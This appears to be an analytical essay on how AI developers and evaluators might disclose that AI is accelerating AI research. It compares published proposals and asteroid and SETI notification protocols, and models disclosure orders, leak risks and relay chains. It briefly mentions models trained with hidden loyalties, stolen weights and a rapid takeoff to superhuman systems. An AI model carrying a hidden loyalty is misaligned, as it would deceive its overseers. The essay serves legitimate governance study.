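A plan called AI 2040 goes much further. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit the pace of AI progress and verify each other's compliance. Under its preferred option, "total research transparency", nearly all algorithms, code and records of experiments would become public immediately. Model weights and some training data would stay inside secure data centres, where anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models.

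To make weights harder to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second and put a copy of everything they sent in a public database. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to extract a model with one terabyte of weights. The limit would slow a theft but not make it impossible, so it works best alongside the database, where other people could notice something strange.

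AI 2040 argues mainly that openness would lead to better decisions, because when the evidence is secret, regulators have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Openness would also reduce the reward for taking risks, since a company that found a faster but more dangerous method would immediately have to share it. And it would make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

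Transparency could let secret projects copy the algorithms. A very rough guess in the plan is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, about 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and about 14% if researchers lived on site and could not communicate with outsiders. If these numbers are right, filtering protects less than one might expect, because researchers can memorise ideas and carry them home. But the plan's supporters admit they are not security experts, and the case for openness depends heavily on the gap between the first two figures. The supporters also worry that if every result became public, companies would avoid safety tests that might embarrass them.

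A company could not safely adopt total transparency alone, because without an agreed limit on speed, its published algorithms would help every competitor go faster. If all companies adopted it, nobody would need a separate acceleration warning, since anyone could see research speeding up.

IFP takes a more moderate position that companies could follow now. It recommends publishing most information about automated AI R&D and giving some particularly sensitive material only to the US government. The published information would include benchmark results for internal models, the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI, and how often humans review or correct its work.

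In reply to the worry about secrecy, IFP says that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most industry-wide measurements, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It also thinks the public interest in a particular company's automation outweighs commercial concerns. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. This exception could become very large, because a company that has just doubled its research speed may well have done so through a breakthrough. Disclosing the speedup but not the technique behind it would keep the exception narrow.

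| Proposal | Results from internal models | Algorithms and code | Outside access to internal models | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Public once models reach an agreed score | Largely private | At least 10,000 researchers | Secret |
| AI 2040 | Public | Public almost immediately | Anyone who buys computing time | Secret |
| IFP | Mostly public | Breakthroughs may go only to the US government | Government experts working inside companies | Secret |

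The main weakness of IFP's position is that it would leave these measurements voluntary. IFP wants the law to require companies to publish only information about managing risk, such as safety frameworks, so a company could publish its framework and withhold an alarming result. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 that IFP discusses, comes closer to closing this gap. It would require a report to the government when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate AI research. But the bill might not cover a model that doubled the pace of research when instructed to, and the report would not go to the public. A law requiring companies to publish a simple speed estimate every quarter would be more useful here than another confidential report.

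### What happened when companies published directly

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to tell the public that AI was speeding up their research. Their announcements reached every audience at once, but outsiders could check very little of them because the figures came from the companies' own messages and logs. Outside researchers could test only whether released models were improving faster.

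A claim about a specific experiment is easier to check than a company-wide percentage. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, but other researchers could repeat the experiment with more people if they had the same task and models.

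The announcements still gave outsiders claims to question. METR published its own estimate for Anthropic, IFP used the companies' results in a plan with 23 recommendations, and Kokotajlo asked the Senate for more transparency. Amodei's call for a slowdown and the support of three competitors were all public, so each could see where the others stood. The effect of the acceleration claims is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, which probably alarmed officials more.

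There is no sign that METR's estimate caused public panic, though some people complain that these statements cause needless alarm. A political overreaction is still possible. IFP worries that a backlash could lead to poorly designed measures, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the uncertainty alongside the estimate and asking for a specific response. The risk would remain if the company stayed silent, because people would probably be angrier if they discovered that it had hidden a speed-up.

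The complaint that such statements serve the companies is harder to answer. A claim that AI does much of a company's research can attract investors, customers and staff even if it worries regulators, and Anthropic made several such claims in the months before it sold shares. OpenAI's admission that its agents often needed human help deserves more trust because it makes the product look less impressive.

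The companies choose which figures to publish and when. They could reduce much of the suspicion by naming a few measures in advance, letting an outside evaluator check them, and publishing them on fixed dates even when the results are disappointing. For example, if Anthropic's next figure for research led by Claude fell from 26% to 20%, publishing it would do more for the company's credibility than publishing another record high.

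## Four orders of disclosure compared on one case

The schemes researchers have proposed for AI set out who should learn what, but mostly not in what order. Astronomers, by contrast, have decided in advance whom to tell, and when, if they find an asteroid that might hit the Earth or a signal from another civilisation.

### How NASA warns of an asteroid

NASA's *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017) sets out these steps:

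1. NASA's planetary defense officer checks the data and decides whether the chance of impact and the object's size justify a notification.
2. NASA's administrator informs the White House. The National Security Council comes first on the agency's list, followed by the White House science office.
3. NASA informs military command centres, the State Department and, if the impact could affect US territory, the Department of Homeland Security.
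4. Congress hears once the White House has acknowledged the message.
5. NASA tells the public about the object, the threat and the uncertainties. The directive gives no deadline for this.

The White House has less control over the news than this apparently executive-first order suggests. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) clarified that NASA can inform other federal agencies without White House approval, particularly when an impact may be only hours away. It also accepted that the public would already know about the asteroid by the time NASA sent a formal notice, because NASA validates its early estimates first.

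NASA's head of science, Nicola Fox, told Congress that the agency first used these procedures in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4 (*Statement of Dr. Nicola J. Fox*, 2025). The asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | A telescope in Chile found the asteroid, and astronomers announced it within 12 hours |
| 27 January 2025 | The estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1% |
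| 29 January | The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations and a group of space agencies |
| 18 February | The estimate peaked at 3.1% |
| 24 February | IAWN gave the all-clear, with the estimate at 0.004% |

IAWN, a worldwide group of observatories and orbit specialists, warns of any object larger than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Its notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance at 1.3%. The UN's space office then passed the notice to member states. But the public could have learned of the risk about a month before the notice. Monitoring centres published the possible 2032 impact right after the discovery, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026).

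IAWN (2025) told a UN subcommittee that it began preparing the formal notice only when three centres, calculating separately, all agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%. At its February meeting, IAWN also decided to write to the UN again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN, 2025). Anyone sending an acceleration warning could also tell recipients what would prompt the next message, so that they know how to interpret silence until then.

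Officials were told first, but they did not necessarily understand the news. *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (The Space Review, 2025) reports that NASA's acting administrator chaired a meeting with officials from other agencies. Many were only weeks into their jobs under a new president, and NASA had to explain to them what was happening.

### How astronomers would announce a signal

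The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has had a voluntary code since 1989. The latest version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). A discoverer should first try to confirm the signal, ideally with help from other organisations using different instruments. The discoverer does not have to disclose this work before confirmation, but may need to correct rumours.

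Once the investigators agree that the evidence is real, the discoverer should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, without telling any government first. Nobody should reply to the signal until international consultations have led to a decision on whether to answer. This last rule separates disclosing the discovery from acting on it. An evaluator could similarly publish a finding and ask governments and companies not to take any irreversible step until others have checked the finding.

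Astronomers therefore publish a 1% chance of an asteroid impact but may keep a probable signal private. This is reasonable if waiting to announce a signal does little harm and a false announcement would damage the whole field. With an asteroid, people may need time to prepare, and specialists elsewhere can recalculate the probability.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Any observatory with a large enough telescope could measure the asteroid 2024 YR4, but a developer owns most of the evidence about its research and can redact it or end an evaluator's access.

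An asteroid's path also stays the same however many people hear about it, but publishing the measurement here can change what the evaluator was measuring. A developer that learns of a warning may slow down, hide some of its work or lobby against the evaluator, and its rivals may speed up.

Further observations settled the question about 2024 YR4 within two months. Disputes about acceleration may last much longer because people disagree about what normal progress looks like. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends fixing the period that defines the baseline. If that period keeps moving, steady acceleration makes the baseline steeper too, and evaluators may never see a break from it.

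AI may also leave less time than astronomers had with 2024 YR4, whose possible impact was almost eight years away. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a full-speed AI takeoff that lasts 18 months and ends with systems that surpass human scientists in every field. With the values the paper assumes, which are not forecasts, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A 30-day delay would use up a third of that second half, so a delay that is harmless early on could do great harm later.

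### An evaluator with 70% confidence

Suppose an outside evaluator with access to the internal models of a privately held American developer concludes, with 70% confidence, that the developer's rate of progress has doubled in three months. Reaching this conclusion much sooner would be hard. In tests on synthetic data, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) detected a doubling about three months after it began.

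The evaluator wants the developer to postpone its next large training run for 30 days while others check the finding. Whichever order it chooses, it tells the developer one day ahead, so that the company can correct factual errors and tighten its security. The developer may redact trade secrets but not the conclusion. The evaluator then considers four orders:

- **Executive first.** The leader's office and CAISI hear on day 1, the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant congressional committees on day 3, UK AISI on day 5, rival developers on day 8 and the public on day 15.
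- **All at once, with graded detail.** On day 1 everyone gets a two-page summary with the estimate, the confidence level and the method. CAISI and UK AISI also get the evidence.
- **Developers first.** Rival developers hear on day 1, governments on day 8 and the public on day 15.
- **Public first.** The evaluator publishes the summary on day 1 and gives governments the evidence on day 8.

| Order | Who can act in the first week | Who can block the warning | Who can check it | What nobody can undo |
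|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive first | The leader and agencies; committees from day 3 | The leader, by pressing the evaluator to delay | CAISI from day 1; UK AISI from day 5 | Measures officials take before others can object |
| All at once | Everyone | Nobody, once the evaluator has sent it | CAISI and UK AISI; rivals and outside researchers in part | Public knowledge of the speed-up |
| Developers first | Developers only | Developers, by asking for more time or ending access | Rivals, by comparing it with their own models | Rivals' knowledge that a competitor has sped up |
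| Public first | Everyone, but without the evidence | Nobody, after publication | Outside researchers, who see only the method until day 8 | Public knowledge, and positions leaders take before seeing the evidence |

Telling everyone at once, but giving some audiences more detail than others, works best here. The evaluator is asking for a pause, and the developer is more likely to agree if it knows its rivals and the government have heard the same request. Publishing the conclusion also does fairly little harm, because METR's similar estimate for Anthropic is already public.

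Warning the public first gives up the same secrecy but leaves the institutes without the evidence for a week. This matters because the finding has a 30% chance of being wrong, and nobody independent could answer the developer's objections during that week. Warning rival developers first is the weakest order. They could tighten their own security and monitoring, but they could not inspect the evidence or make the developer pause.

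The evaluator might prefer to wait for a second opinion. Suppose CAISI would reach the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not progress had doubled. If CAISI agreed with the evaluator, confidence that progress had doubled would rise from 70% to 90%. If it disagreed, confidence would fall to 37%, which is still high enough to tell people about. The second opinion should therefore affect how drastic the response is, but the evaluator does not need to wait for it before telling people.

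This calculation assumes that CAISI's errors are independent of the evaluator's. If both use the same misleading benchmark, CAISI's agreement adds little. Several observatories tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 so that a fault at one of them could not mislead everyone. CAISI should likewise use some tests that the evaluator did not.

### Illustration: passing a warning down a chain

The executive-first order becomes much riskier if the evaluator tells only the leader and relies on each audience to tell the next. If each of four audiences passes the warning on with probability 0.8, the warning reaches the end of the chain with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The number of audiences and the probability are both invented, and the table varies them.

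| Chance that each audience passes it on | Two audiences | Four audiences | Six audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the four audiences decide independently, which is doubtful. Evidence that persuades the leader's staff will probably persuade a committee chair too. In the extreme case, either all four audiences pass the warning on or none does, and it gets through 80% of the time. One audience's action can also make another less likely to act, since an official who hears that the leader has acted may assume that everyone else already knows and tell nobody. If no two audiences ever fail together, the four 20% risks add up to 80%, and the warning gets through 20% of the time.

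The true figure for this example could therefore be anywhere between 20% and 80%. The evaluator can avoid most of the problem by writing to every audience itself. In the executive-first order above, the leader would then have to persuade the evaluator to stop, which is harder than not forwarding a letter.

### Illustration: how soon a secret leaks

A slow sequence also gives people more time to leak the warning. If 50 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

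| People who know | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| 50 | 11% | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 37% | 87% | Over 99% |

Each person's risk of leaking matters as much as the number of people told. Among 50 people, the chance of a leak within a month is about 10% if each has a monthly risk of 0.2%, and 92% if each has a risk of 5%.

Here too, people's decisions are unlikely to be independent. Fifty people who share an office and trust one another may all stay silent, or one alarming meeting may prompt several of them to call reporters. The chance of a leak in the original example would be just 1% if everyone always made the same decision, and 50% if no two people ever leaked in the same month. The individual risks can also change. Staff who think officials are burying the warning have more reason to leak it, so trying to block disclosure could cause a leak.

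Nobody has measured these rates for acceleration warnings. The tables therefore cannot predict a particular leak, but they suggest that an evaluator planning two weeks of silence should have its public summary ready on the first day.

### A hostile executive, a stolen model and weaker evidence

Suppose the evaluator has good reason to think the leader will suppress the warning or use it to start a secret project. Telling the executive first is now the worst order, because it gives the leader two weeks to do either. Telling everyone at once still works best. The evaluator should make sure UK AISI and the congressional committees also have the evidence, as far as export controls allow, so that the executive does not control the only government copy. Telling the public first is nearly as good, and is better if preparing all the messages would alert the leader in advance.

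Suppose instead that thieves have copied the model. The executive-first order works best here, because intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can try to trace the copy, and an immediate public announcement would alert the thieves that someone had noticed. Rival developers should hear on the same day how the thieves got in, since their own systems may have the same weakness, but they do not need to know how fast the developer's research is going. The public should hear as soon as this work is finished, by day 15 at the latest. Once a foreign government is running the model in its own data centres, further secrecy mainly keeps the news from everyone else.

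Now suppose that nobody has stolen anything but the evaluator is only 30% confident. A check by CAISI with the same 80% accuracy would raise its confidence to 63% or lower it to 10%. Either result could change the decision, so the check is worth waiting for. A limited form of executive first works best here. The evaluator gives its evidence to CAISI and UK AISI, tells the leader's office only that a check is under way, and sets a 30-day limit.

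Astronomers can publish much smaller probabilities without causing alarm, partly because they do so routinely. An evaluator that already released a monthly estimate could include the 30% figure in the next one. Without that routine, a special announcement would probably make the finding seem stronger than it was. If the 30 days end and the institutes still disagree with the evaluator, it should publish both estimates and explain the difference.
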